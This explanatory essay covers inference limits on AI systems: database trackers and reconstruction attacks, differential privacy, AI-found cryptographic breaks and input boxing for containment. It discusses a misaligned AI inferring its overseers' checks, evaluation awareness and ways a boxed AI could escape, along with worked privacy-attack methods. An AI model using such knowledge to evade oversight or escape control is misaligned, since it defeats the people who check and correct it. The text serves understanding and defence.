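# Limiting what AI systems can infer about hidden facts from partial observations

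## What it means to limit inference, and where it can be done

Limiting inference means keeping an AI system from working out a fact that its designers have withheld from it, such as a patient's diagnosis, the author of an anonymous post, a method for making a toxin or the answers to a test. Deleting the fact is usually easier than preventing the system from inferring it, because much of the remaining data is correlated with it and developers build machine-learning systems to find correlations. Statisticians and database researchers faced the same problem decades before language models existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

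### A deleted diagnosis

A hospital that deletes the diagnosis from a medical record but leaves the prescriptions denies an AI system access to the diagnosis, but may do almost nothing to stop the system from inferring it. *Agreement in All-in-One Dataset between Diagnosis and Prescribed Medication* (Sekine and Nakajima, 2023) linked diagnoses, prescriptions and health checkups for 10,183,619 people in and around Tokyo. Of these people, 12.7% had a diabetes diagnosis, compared with 99.5% of the 81,290 who had a prescription for one brand of metformin, a diabetes drug. An AI system that guessed "diabetes" from that prescription would be wrong for about one in 220 patients.

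*Data Security* (Denning and Denning, 1979) distinguishes access controls, which determine who may read which file, from inference controls, which are meant to stop someone from deducing a confidential value from answers they are allowed to have. In its example, a questioner may ask a medical database only for counts. He asks how many patients are married men aged 45 to 50 with two children, a Harvard law degree and a job as a bank vice-president, and the answer is 1. He knows that a man named Fenwick fits this description, so he asks again and adds "took drugs for depression" to the criteria. An answer of 1 means that Fenwick took them and 0 means that he did not, so the questioner finds out without opening Fenwick's file.

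*The Tracker*, by Denning, Denning and Schwartz, showed that a questioner can almost always get around a database's refusal to answer questions about very small groups. Suppose a database of eight political donors answers only questions that cover between two and six people. It will report that journalists gave $8,500 in total and that male journalists gave $3,500. The difference, $5,000, is the donation of the only female journalist. Access control would be enough by itself only if every field in a database were independent of every other field, and the fields in real records are far from independent.

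A *hidden fact* is a quantity, identity, intention or piece of knowledge that a designer wants an AI system not to learn, in this case the diagnosis. A *partial observation* is data that depends on the hidden fact without stating it, in this case the prescription. The *prior* is the probability of each possible answer before the observation, and the *posterior* is the probability afterward. For diabetes, the prior is 12.7% and the posterior is 99.5%.

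Information comes in *bits*. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely beforehand. The diabetes question is lopsided, so its answer is worth less than that. For a probability p of "yes", the uncertainty in bits is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which comes to 0.55 for the prior and 0.04 for the posterior. A single line in the record has removed more than nine tenths of the uncertainty. The absence of that line does very little. Among people with no prescription for this brand, the diabetes rate is still 12.0%, because most people with the diagnosis were not taking it.

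The prescription also serves as a *proxy*, a permitted variable that can be used to estimate a hidden one because the two are correlated. Epidemiologists use proxies deliberately. *Parkinson's disease in real life healthcare organization database* describes an algorithm that identifies Parkinson's patients among more than five million people by their pharmacy purchases, which works because most Parkinson's drugs are unique to the disease. *The predictability of claim-data-based comorbidity-adjusted models could be improved* uses drugs to fill in diagnoses missing from insurance claims, but leaves out the antidepressant paroxetine because doctors also prescribe it for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Some proxies indicate a condition that people might not expect. Of the patients in Sekine and Nakajima's data who took a certain vitamin K preparation, 1.9% were diagnosed with vitamin K deficiency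 and 92.1% with osteoporosis. Whoever removes proxies from a record has to know which variables are proxies, and a system trained on more medical data than any clerk has read may find some that a clerk would miss.

Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, had to distinguish memorization from inference when they tested whether a language model would disclose diagnoses it had memorized from patients' notes. Some prompts contained a patient's name and a partial list of medications. The researchers removed the drugs associated with the diagnosis from these lists, because otherwise the model might have inferred the diagnosis from what those drugs treat. They also compared patients in the training data with similar patients outside it, because age and sex alone can support a decent guess.

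### Why training to predict leads to inference

Developers first train a language model on a huge collection of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model is a network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable, and repeats this across the collection. Later rounds of training use example answers, or scores for good and bad answers, to turn the predictor into an assistant. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed. The model takes an input, which may include documents, records and earlier conversation, computes layers of intermediate numbers (its internal representations) and produces its answer token by token. An agent is a model with tools, which means that surrounding software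 lets it search, open files or run code, and returns the results as further input.

In this process, the model learns to track hidden causes without being instructed to, because they help it predict visible data. For example, someone who has lost a job writes differently about money, sleep and Monday mornings. A model that has inferred the job loss will predict what they write on all three subjects better than a model that treats each sentence separately.

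Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, observed this in a setting small enough to check by hand. They trained 45 transformers (the network design behind most language models), each with 4,051 weights, on artificial sequences. Each group of three symbols contained a "parent" with two equally likely values and two "children", each of which matched the parent's value with a fixed probability. The order was random, so the parent often came after one or both children.

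If the match probability is 0.8, an ideal predictor starts by giving each value of the parent a 50% chance. One "plus" child raises the probability of "plus" to 80%. A second child that agrees raises it to 94%, since 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.94, and one that disagrees returns it to 50%. The trained models had an internal quantity that behaved approximately like this estimate. When the researchers altered it, the models' predictions shifted as Bayes's rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, predicts.

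For one set of symbols, the researchers withheld the parent whenever it followed both children, so the models were never trained to infer that parent from its children. They still inferred it with an error far below that of random guessing, though about ten times their overall error. This suggests that a method of inference learned from cases where training included the answer can carry over to a case where it did not. But this was a toy experiment, and the parent symbol appeared elsewhere in training, so it does not show that a model can recover a cause that was never written down.

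There is a general reason to expect such behavior. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a "belief state" as a summary of the text so far that is as good for predicting the rest as the full text would be. In symbols, b is a belief state for the history X₁…Xₜ if

E[f(future) | b] = E[f(future) | X₁…Xₜ]

for every bounded function f of the future tokens. Suppose two histories point to different hidden causes, and the causes lead to different continuations. A summary that lumps the two histories together will then predict worse, so training pushes against lumping them. The same reasoning marks out the exception: a hidden fact that makes no difference to any later token earns the model nothing, and there is no pressure to track it. Real models only approximate belief states, but they get closer as they predict better.

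A model can also use an estimate without being able to state it. For example, a model can predict a customer's next message more easily if it internally tracks how angry the customer is, but nothing in its training requires it to be able to report that anger in words. So when a model denies knowing a hidden fact, the denial is weak evidence that it hasn't inferred the fact.

### Why designers want limits

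Some knowledge is dangerous in itself. Developers can train a model to refuse questions about making a nerve agent, but users find ways around refusals, whereas a model that lacks the knowledge cannot provide it. However, these are facts about nature, and they follow from other chemistry and biology that developers want the model to know well.

Privacy concerns facts about one person, and a model can cause harm by inferring those facts even if no file leaks. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) used fairly simple models to infer sensitive attributes from Reddit comments. It suggests that large language models may learn the same links between wording and personal traits during training, even if nobody designs them to. This claim about large models is a conjecture, though the argument about prediction gives it some support.

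Designers may also want to keep a system from inferring details about its operators. A system whose goals conflict with its operators' goals would gain from knowing when they check its work, what they overlook and which arguments persuade them. It could infer much of this from ordinary text about people, even without any documents about the operators themselves.

Inference can also be limited in tests. An exam score measures ability only if the system has not seen the answers, so testers keep a *holdout set*, test data reserved for measurement. In a safety test, the model may also be able to tell that it is being tested, an ability known as *evaluation awareness*. If it can, its good behavior may be weak evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time. Here the hidden fact is that the model is being tested, and the partial observations are the details that differ between a staged task and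 a real one.

### Where a limit can go

Designers can limit inference at five points, from the training text to the reactions a finished system receives. The table shows the diabetes case at each point.

| Point | What the designer does | In the diabetes case | What is left to infer from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Removes documents or passages on a subject before training (*data filtering*) | Leaves out texts that connect metformin with diabetes | Texts that mention metformin and blood sugar together |
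| Trained model | Changes the model so that it no longer has a piece of knowledge (*unlearning*), or so that nobody can read an attribute from its internal representations (*concept erasure*) | Weakens the learned link between drug and disease | Related medical knowledge still in the weights |
| Inputs in use | Deletes, blurs or rations what the model reads | Removes the prescriptions along with the diagnosis | Lab values, diet advice, appointments with an eye clinic |
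| Tool access | Restricts which sources an agent may consult, and in what combination | Lets the agent open the pharmacy file or the patient list, never both | Any third source that overlaps with each |
| Feedback | Restricts the scores, corrections and reactions that come back | Does not reveal which guesses about patients were right | What users do in response to an answer |

To infer the diagnosis, the system needs both the general link (people on metformin nearly always have diabetes) and the particular observation (this patient takes metformin). Designers can try to remove the link by changing the training data or the trained model, or withhold the observation by restricting inputs and tools. Either would prevent the inference if it were complete, but removing the link makes the model useless as a pharmacist's assistant for every patient, whereas withholding the observation only makes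 it worse at helping this one. The tradeoff is different for dangerous knowledge, because the general link is often what the designer wants to hide.

Feedback is the easiest of the five to overlook. A system that submits guesses about a hidden answer and is told "right" or "wrong" receives up to one bit of information per guess, even if nothing it reads gives the answer away. Similarly, when a developer keeps adjusting a model to improve its score on a secret test, the score carries information about the answers, and after enough rounds some of that information ends up in the model.

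### From statistical tables to confined machines

The early literature dealt with programs that leaked information and people who deduced confidential facts from statistics. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered how to prevent a program from transmitting information to any other program except its caller, which limits what gets out. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius defined disclosure in terms of inference, saying that it happens when a release of statistics allows a value for an individual to be determined more accurately than it could be without the release. The US Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure and Disclosure-Avoidance Techniques* (1978) reprinted his treatment nearly word for word, with a warning that demanding zero risk in this sense would end a large proportion of all releases. By 1983, Denning and Schlorer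 reported in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* that most studies of database controls over the previous decade had found them easy to evade, too restrictive of the flow of information or prohibitively expensive to run, though they thought newer ones more promising. Separately, Eric Drexler had suggested confining superhuman machines so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, considered this impractical, and satchlj, in *satchlj's shortform*, quotes his reason, which is that a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers would in time come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set him free. Such advice works only if the prisoner understands his jailers, which is the argument for *input boxing*, containing an AI system by limiting the information that reaches it.

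Dalenius's standard later proved unattainable. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, illustrate why with a database that publishes the average height of women by nationality. Someone who has heard that Terry Gross, the American radio host, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can now work out her exact height without using any record about her. Their theorem shows that, for a broad class of databases that give useful answers, there is some piece of outside information that is nearly worthless alone but exposes a secret when combined with those answers. The proof constructs this information by encrypting the secret with a key that anyone who has the answers can compute. Dwork and Naor concede that such an adversary is arguably contrived. They conclude that protection has to take outside information into account,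 and they argue for *differential privacy*, which limits how much any one person's data can change the probability of any output. A language model already has outside information on almost every subject, so limiting what it can infer is harder than limiting what a person querying a database in the 1970s could infer.

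## How many weak observations add up to a firm conclusion

A thousand faint clues can leave an AI system as sure of a hidden fact as one plain statement would. Bayes's rule determines how many clues it takes, and the arithmetic is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 80%, for example, is odds of 4 to 1. In this form the rule is

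posterior odds = prior odds × P(observation if the claim is true) / P(observation if the claim is false).

Statisticians call the fraction the likelihood ratio. It is above 1,000 for the metformin prescription in Sekine and Nakajima's data, so one line of a record nearly settled the diagnosis. Most clues have ratios close to 1.

If observations are independent of one another apart from their common link to the claim, their likelihood ratios multiply, so the logarithms add:

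log₂(posterior odds) = log₂(prior odds) + log₂(LR₁) + log₂(LR₂) + …

Each term is an amount of evidence in bits. One bit doubles the odds, and minus one bit halves them.

### A coin that lands heads 55% of the time

Suppose that a coin is either fair or biased so that it lands heads 55% of the time. Heads multiplies the odds of bias by 0.55/0.50 = 1.1, a gain of 0.138 bits. Tails multiplies them by 0.45/0.50 = 0.9, a loss of 0.152 bits. If the coin really is biased, heads comes up slightly more often than tails, and the average gain per toss is

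0.55 × 0.1375 − 0.45 × 0.1520 ≈ 0.0072 bits.

To go from odds of 1,000 to 1 against bias to 1,000 to 1 in favor, an observer must multiply the odds by a million, which takes 19.9 bits of evidence, or about 2,760 tosses on average. Luck makes a large difference, because the evidence from 2,760 tosses has a standard deviation of 7.6 bits. An observer who wants a 95% chance of reaching 1,000 to 1 in favor needs about 5,100 tosses.

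Recording that many tosses would be tedious for a person, but a language model reads that many words in one long article. Halving a small bias quadruples the number of tosses needed, because the information per toss grows with the square of the bias. A coin that lands heads 52.5% of the time is half as biased as one that lands heads 55% of the time, so it takes four times as many tosses, about 11,000. Similarly, a designer who blurs a proxy until it is half as strong makes the system collect four times as much data. This delays the conclusion but doesn't prevent it unless the data runs out first.

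### When observations are correlated

Words in an article are not independent tosses. Three newspaper stories copied from one press release are worth about as much as the press release, and a system that counts them as three separate confirmations will be too confident. For n equally noisy measurements of one quantity, whose errors have a correlation of ρ with each other, the average is only as accurate as the average of

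n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent measurements. With ρ = 0.1, a thousand measurements are worth about ten, and a million are still worth only ten. Designers can exploit this by making the errors in what a system sees repeat, so that it cannot average them away.

But shared errors can help the observer. If a database adds the same random error to two totals, subtracting one total from the other removes the error.

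An observation that is independent of the hidden fact has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, whose logarithm is 0. *Mutual information*, the average number of bits that observing one variable gives about another, expresses the same point. For a hidden fact H and an observation X it is

I(H; X) = Σ P(h, x) log₂ [P(h, x) / (P(h) P(x))],

summed over all combinations of values. Independence means that P(h, x) = P(h)P(x), so every logarithm is 0 and so is the sum. If H and X each have only two values, zero correlation is enough to guarantee this. With more values it may not be. Suppose that a hormone level is low, normal or high with equal frequency, and that patients with either abnormal level take the same pill. The correlation between the level and the pill is zero because low and high cancel out, yet anyone who sees the pill knows that the level is abnormal. A designer who screens for proxies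 by ordinary correlation would miss it.

Screening observations one at a time can also fail. Here the hidden fact is whether two fair coins match:

| Coin A | Coin B | Hidden fact |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | Match |
| Heads | Tails | Differ |
| Tails | Heads | Differ |
| Tails | Tails | Match |

Imagine that two fair coins are flipped and the hidden fact is whether they match. Seeing one coin leaves the chance of a match at 50%, so each coin alone has zero mutual information with the answer, but seeing both reveals it. This is an extreme case of *aggregation*, which means combining harmless observations into a harmful conclusion. The log-likelihood ratios do not add here, because once someone knows whether the coins match, either coin determines the other.

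### Subtraction and trackers

Databases that release only totals offer many such combinations. Suppose that a hospital lets a questioner ask for the total number of counseling sessions that a group of employees attended, as long as the group has between two and six members. The full table, which the questioner cannot see, is this:

| Employee | Job | Lives | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Nurse | North | 0 |
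| Ben | Nurse | South | 4 |
| Cora | Porter | North | 2 |
| Dev | Porter | South | 0 |
| Ema | Surgeon | North | 9 |
| Finn | Nurse | North | 1 |
| Gita | Porter | South | 3 |
| Hal | Nurse | South | 0 |

The questioner knows that Ema is the only surgeon, and can work out her number of sessions by the same subtraction that exposed the journalist's donation. Nurses and surgeons together had 14 sessions and nurses had 5, so Ema had 9.

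Subtraction of this kind requires a pair of groups that differ only by the target. The general tracker, which Denning, Denning and Schwartz described, works for any target. The questioner picks one trait T that splits the staff fairly evenly, such as living in the north. For any small group C,

total(C) = total(C or T) + total(C or not T) − total(T) − total(not T).

The groups "surgeon or north" and "surgeon or south" together include the surgeon twice and every other employee once. Their totals are 12 and 16. The totals for north and south are 12 and 7, so the surgeon's total is 12 + 16 − 12 − 7 = 9. Every group in the calculation has four or five members. The questioner does not need to know where Ema lives, and can reuse the north and south totals to find out about anyone else a description can single out.

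If the smallest group the database allows has k of the n staff members, a tracker works whenever its trait T covers at least 2k and at most n − 2k people. To rule out every such trait by raising k, the database would have to refuse questions about any group smaller than a quarter of the staff.

### Reconstruction from inaccurate answers

Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed in 2003 that adding a small error to every answer does little to protect secret data if an attacker can ask many questions. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov, Schutzman and colleagues, 2020) explains the result with a database in which each of n people has one secret bit, such as whether they have a disease. An attacker who already knows everything else about them may ask how many people with certain traits have the disease, but may not ask about anyone by name.

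In the exhaustive version of the attack, the attacker asks about every possible subset of the people, then searches for any assignment of secrets that fits all the answers within the permitted error. Suppose there are 1,000 people, each answer is off by at most 10, and a candidate assignment marks 21 people who have the disease as healthy. The database's answer to the question covering exactly those 21 people was at least 11, but the candidate implies 0. That gap exceeds the permitted error, so the attacker discards the candidate. The same argument rules out any candidate that marks 21 healthy people as having the disease. A surviving candidate can therefore be wrong about at most 20 people with the disease and 20 without it, so at least 96% of its secrets are correct. In general, with n people and errors of up to αn, the attacker gets at most 4αn secrets wrong, so even with 5% errors the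 attacker recovers at least 80% of the secrets.

For 1,000 people this takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ questions, a number with 302 digits. Dinur and Nissim's efficient version needs only a number of random questions proportional to n, but the answers must be more accurate. It allows each secret to be any value between 0 and 1, uses linear programming (a standard method for satisfying many linear constraints at once) to find values that fit the answers, and rounds each value to 0 or 1.

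| | Exhaustive attack | Efficient attack |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 2ⁿ | Proportional to n |
| Error it can tolerate | A fixed percentage of n | Well below √n |
| People left unrecovered, for errors of up to E | At most 4E | At most a constant times E² |

For a million people, √n is 1,000, so a database that adds errors of a few dozen to each count would still reveal nearly everyone's secret, even though its counts would be very inaccurate for a village. Making some of the answers wildly wrong doesn't protect people much either. According to Cohen and colleagues, the efficient attack works if at least 75% of the answers are accurate, and an inefficient one works with 51%.

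These attacks also work in practice. Some of the same researchers used them against Diffix, a family of commercial systems designed to protect the data behind their statistics. In 2018 the US Census Bureau carried out a larger demonstration, which led it to adopt differential privacy for data products from the 2020 census.

Blocking reconstruction still does not protect everyone. A database operator could discard a random half of the records and scale up the answers computed from the rest. No attacker could then recover 75% of the secrets, since half of them are gone, but the answers might expose everything about the people whose records remain.

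### Why no absolute promise can hold

Dwork and Naor's theorem shows that, for a broad class of useful databases, no design can guarantee that nobody will learn anything about an individual from the answers. The two coins above illustrate the core of the proof. Let coin A be a secret about Terry Gross, the radio host in their example, and let coin B be something that anyone can work out from the database's answers but can only guess at otherwise. Suppose someone has heard whether A and B match. That person learns nothing about the secret until the database publishes its answers, and can then work out B and therefore A. The full proof also covers longer secrets and answers that are only partly unpredictable.

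Encryption seems to achieve what the theorem rules out, since an eavesdropper learns nothing useful from a well-encrypted message. This works because only the intended reader has the key. With a statistical database, the same person is supposed to learn from the answers but not learn too much. A designer who gives an AI system data to work with, and hopes it will not infer a hidden fact from that data, has the same problem.

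The rumor would expose Gross even if the database had no record of her, so handling her record differently could not have protected her. Designers can keep a weaker promise, that the answers would have been nearly as likely without her data.

### Differential privacy as a limit on odds

*Differential privacy* turns that promise into an inequality. Let M be a procedure that takes a dataset and produces a partly random output. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set S of possible outputs,

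P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

With δ = 0, the inequality keeps the likelihood ratio between D and D′ at or below e^ε and, because the two datasets can be swapped, at or above e^−ε. By Bayes's rule, one answer can therefore change the odds that an observer who knows everyone else's data assigns to a fact about the last person by at most a factor of e^ε. For ε = 0.1, that factor is 1.105. If the observer began with a 10% probability that the person has diabetes, one answer can raise it to at most 10.9%. One toss of the 55% coin has about the same maximum effect.

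The usual method for a count is to add Laplace noise, which is random noise with probability proportional to e^(−ε|noise|). One person can change the true count by at most 1. That shifts the noise curve by at most 1, so the probability of any published number changes by at most a factor of e^ε. At ε = 0.1 the average error is ten people, which hardly matters when counting people in a city but makes a count useless in a hospital ward with twelve patients.

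The bound holds regardless of what the observer already knows or how much computing power it has. Later analysis of the output cannot weaken it, so it applies equally to a clerk and a very capable AI system.

It does weaken as the answers accumulate. If each of k answers satisfies the inequality with ε and δ = 0, all of them together satisfy it with kε, because the likelihood ratios multiply and their logarithms add. A hundred answers at 0.1 thus have a total of 10. But this assumes that every answer pushes the odds in the same direction as far as it can, like a coin that comes up tails a hundred times. Usually the pushes mostly cancel. A theorem called advanced composition takes account of this by allowing a small δ, roughly the probability that the bound fails, and gives the total as

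ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

For 100 answers and δ = 0.00001, the first term is 4.80 and the second is 1.05, so the total is about 5.9.

| Answers at ε = 0.1 | Simple addition | Advanced composition, δ = 0.00001 | Largest change in odds, using the smaller total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 times |
| 100 | 10 | 5.9 | About 350 times |
| 1,000 | 100 | 25.7 | Over 100 billion times |

Suppose an observer starts at 1,000 to 1 against a claim about someone. After 100 answers, simple addition limits the observer's confidence in the claim to 96%, and advanced composition limits it to 26%, apart from the small chance δ. After 1,000 answers, neither limit offers useful protection. Designers therefore set a *privacy budget*, a limit on the total leakage, and stop answering or add more noise once the answers have used it up. Each score a developer gets from a secret test uses up part of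 a similar budget.

The budget also explains the √n in the reconstruction attack. To stay within a fixed budget while answering about n questions, a designer has to shrink the ε for each answer in proportion to 1/√n. The noise on each answer then grows in proportion to √n, which is the level at which the efficient attack stops working. Cohen and colleagues point out that in some cases, a slight loss of accuracy is enough to turn a database that exposes nearly everyone into one with strong protection.

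### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy does not hide facts about a population. Suppose Sekine and Nakajima had added enough noise to make their metformin figures differentially private at ε = 0.1. Errors of about ten people would hardly change a rate based on 81,290 patients, so anyone could still learn that nearly everyone on the drug has diabetes. An AI system that sees a patient's metformin prescription could then infer that the patient probably has diabetes, even if they were never in the study. Differential privacy is meant to allow this, since the purpose of medical statistics is to find such links. But this makes it a poor fit for hiding a general fact, such as how to make a toxin.

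The inequality also covers only one person's data at a time. If k people's data change together, the exponent becomes kε. This matters for relatives who share an inherited condition and for anyone whose friends write about them. Similarly, if a designer applied differential privacy to each training document separately, the exponent for a fact that appears in 100 documents would be 100 times as large as for a fact that appears in one.

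The definition of differential privacy sets no maximum for ε, so a company can truthfully advertise differential privacy with ε = 10, which permits a 22,000-fold change in the odds.

### Removing information and making it costly to find

So far we have assumed that the observer can compute every consequence of what it sees. Real systems can't, and some ways of hiding a fact rely on that limit.

With *information-theoretic* hiding, the fact is not in the data. In a one-time pad, for example, a sender flips a fair coin for each bit of a message, reverses the bit if the coin lands heads, and transmits the result. Without a record of the coin tosses, an observer can't narrow down the message, because every message of that length had the same probability of producing the transmission. The likelihood ratio between any two messages is 1, and unlimited computing power would not help. Deleting a fact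 hides it just as well if nothing in the remaining data depends on it. Noise hides a fact partially, with ε limiting how much the data can reveal.

With *computational* hiding, the data does determine the fact, and only the difficulty of working it out protects it. Ordinary encryption reuses a short key for a lot of text. AES-128, a standard cipher, has 2¹²⁸ possible keys, but a few hundred bits of known text and its encrypted version will almost certainly fit only one of them. The key stays hidden because nobody knows a practical way to find it, and a better algorithm could change that without any new data.

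Many facts that designers try to withhold from AI systems are at best computationally hidden, meaning that the available information implies them but inferring them takes a lot of computation. For example, a chemistry textbook with its sections on toxins removed may still contain enough information to work out how to make a toxin. Cryptographers publish estimates of how much computation it takes to break a cipher, but nobody has a comparable estimate for inferring the missing chemistry, and the amount is likely to fall as models improve.

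### The seeds that came from a clock

Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) concerns a fact that stayed hidden for a quarter of a century even though the evidence was public. ECDSA is a widely used digital signature method based on elliptic curves. When the US standards agency NIST adopted a set of curves in 2000, it published a "seed" for each, a number that determines one of the curve's coefficients. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without saying where they came from, and some people suspected that the NSA had chosen them to give the curves a secret weakness. The best available story was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had generated them from a joke about himself and a colleague deserving a raise.

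Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) describes how an internal Claude model found the origin in less than half an hour after an employee asked it to, without giving it any hints. The model set the joke aside and guessed that the original program had used one of the random number generators common in the 1990s. It compared 34 combinations with the published seeds and found that in several of them the top bit positions of each 32-bit block were always zero, as they would be with lrand48, a generator from the standard C library. The probability of this happening by chance was 1 in 5,810, which is about 12.5 bits of evidence. If that figure is for a single combination, about one in 170 searches through 34 combinations would turn up such a coincidence, so the result was a good lead but not yet proof.

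Other seeds preserved less of each output. For these, the model used lattice reduction, which can recover a generator's internal state from fragments, and then ran the generator backward to its starting value. The ten starting values it recovered were all clock times between May 1997 and April 1998.

Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, checked the result by writing his own version of the program. It produces the seed of P-256, the most popular curve, as its 1,842nd candidate when started with the time 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997. The generator accepts 2³² starting values, so the first 1,842 candidates from all of them total about 2⁴³. A seed has 160 bits, so an unrelated one would appear among these candidates with a probability of about 1 in 2¹¹⁷, which is low enough to outweigh any reasonable prior doubt about the result.

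Valsorda also counted bits to address the suspicion of a backdoor. Two cryptographers had described a technique for planting a weakness that would require 70 bits of freedom in choosing the seed. Even if the NSA could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, it would have had barely 30 bits. The program produces about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and nobody has found out why the agency skipped the rest.

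No one had protected this fact with a cipher. Anyone who knew which generator to use could have tried every clock time from the late 1990s long before 2026, and the hard part was finding the right generator. The case is therefore good evidence against relying on obscurity, but we can learn little from it about hiding methods that experts have designed to resist attack.

### HAWK's missing margin

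HAWK is a digital signature scheme that its designers intended to be secure even against quantum computers. As a candidate for a US standard, it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. A HAWK public key contains, in principle, enough information to find the private key. The scheme's security depends on how hard it is to solve a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

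In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. Earlier work had shown that an attack would be possible if someone could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice, which the model did. Several copies of the model worked together, and one worked out how to use the key idea after another had dismissed it as infeasible. The researcher who supervised them had a background in theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert, and mostly advised on managing the project.

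The attack halves the effective key size, so HAWK would need keys twice as long for the same security, which would remove much of its appeal. For the small version, HAWK-256, the estimated work needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK-256 exists as a target for researchers to attack (The Hacker News, 2026), and the versions meant for real security are HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024. Those remain impractical to break because the work still grows exponentially with key size. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that the designers nevertheless withdrew HAWK from consideration.

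The same model made much less progress against AES, which cryptographers have studied far more. Anthropic reports that the model made the best known attack on a weakened version, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten, 200 to 800 times faster. That attack still requires encrypting 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice, and it does not break the full cipher.

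## Limiting how much data reaches a system

Better methods of attack cannot uncover a fact that the available data does not depend on, but they could uncover HAWK's private keys. Justin Shovelain and Elliot McKernon of Convergence Analysis, an AI safety research group, base their proposal for input boxing on this principle. They would restrict an AI system's inputs so that it never knows enough about its surroundings to escape. Most other containment plans restrict the system's outputs, such as the messages it can send and the machines it can operate.

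They treat information as a balance:

information held = starting knowledge + information taken in − information used.

Starting knowledge includes everything the system learned in training. The system cannot carry out an action such as escaping without a certain amount of information about the outside world. Shovelain and McKernon assume that the system draws every conclusion its data allows, so this limit would apply no matter how intelligent it became.

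A system that has received less data than the threshold may still guess the hidden fact. Suppose a door has a random 20-bit code, which allows about a million possibilities. A system that has learned 12 bits of the code lacks only 8, so it has a 1 in 256 chance of opening the door on its first try. If the keypad allows unlimited attempts, the system needs at most 256, because each rejection eliminates a candidate. A designer therefore has to limit attempts as well as data.

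The subtraction in the formula is also questionable. Information about a changing situation, such as where a guard is standing, goes out of date once the system has acted on it, but knowledge of how locks work remains just as useful.

Limiting the data a system receives is also difficult. Shovelain and McKernon imagine a system whose only sensor is a crude camera for reading instructions. Nearby voices vibrate the camera and magnetic fields disturb its image, leaving traces of both in the picture. Even a camera with 64 by 64 pixels, 8 bits per pixel and one frame per second can deliver 2.8 billion bits a day. Most of those bits would be worthless, but the designer would have to know which ones were useful.

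### Observation and control

The mathematical support for input boxing comes from control theory. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, consider a controller that acts on a system to make its state more predictable. They measure unpredictability by entropy, the standard name for uncertainty in bits. If S is the state before the action and A is the action, then

reduction in entropy ≤ largest reduction possible without observing + I(S; A).

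The last term is the mutual information between state and action, which cannot exceed the information the controller has observed about the state. So each bit observed adds at most one bit to what a controller could achieve without observing the state.

For example, suppose a controller needs to make sure a lamp is off. The lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and the controller can either flip the switch or leave it alone. Without looking, it has a 50% chance of success whatever it does. If it looks, it gains one bit of information and can always succeed by flipping the switch only when the lamp is on. But a controller with a button that turns the lamp off whether or not it was on would not need to look. Real environments allow many actions like this, such as cutting the power to a building to turn off its lights without knowing which ones are on.

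*Proof Explained* gives a simple proof that sorts the cases by the action the controller chose. Within each group the action is the same, so the controller behaves exactly like a blind one that started with a narrower range of possible states. It can't reduce the entropy in that group by more than the best blind controller could. The narrowing reduces entropy by I(S; A) bits on average, and merging the groups again can only add uncertainty.

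The phrase "possible without observing" refers to the best result a blind controller, one that doesn't observe, could get from any starting point, not just the current one. For example, a machine has 32 settings. If the controller names the current setting, the machine moves to setting 0. Otherwise, it jumps at random to one of the other 31. The current setting is equally likely to be either of two, so the entropy is 1 bit. A controller that observes the setting lowers the entropy to 0. One that has to guess is wrong half the time, and the entropy rises to about 3.5 bits. From this starting point, one observed bit makes a difference of about 3.5 bits. The theorem still holds, because a blind controller that started with a known setting would also end with an entropy of 0.

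The bound also covers only a single action, as *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) specifies, so when a system acts, sees the result and acts again, the bound applies separately to each action. And because the bound concerns only predictability, it does not restrict a system from pressing buttons at random in a power station, which may do great damage while making the station's state less predictable.

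To use input boxing, a designer would also need to know how much information a dangerous action requires. Shovelain and McKernon offer no figure for an escape, but *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) answers a related question for simple worlds with n states and m possible actions in each. A policy lists what to do in each state. If all possible rules for how such a world responds are equally likely beforehand, the best policy contains n log₂ m bits of information about the rules. For 1,000 states and four actions, this is 2,000 bits, or about 250 characters of plain text. The real world has far more states, but it is also much more regular, and a system could do harm with a policy far from the best.

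### A password worth a million bits

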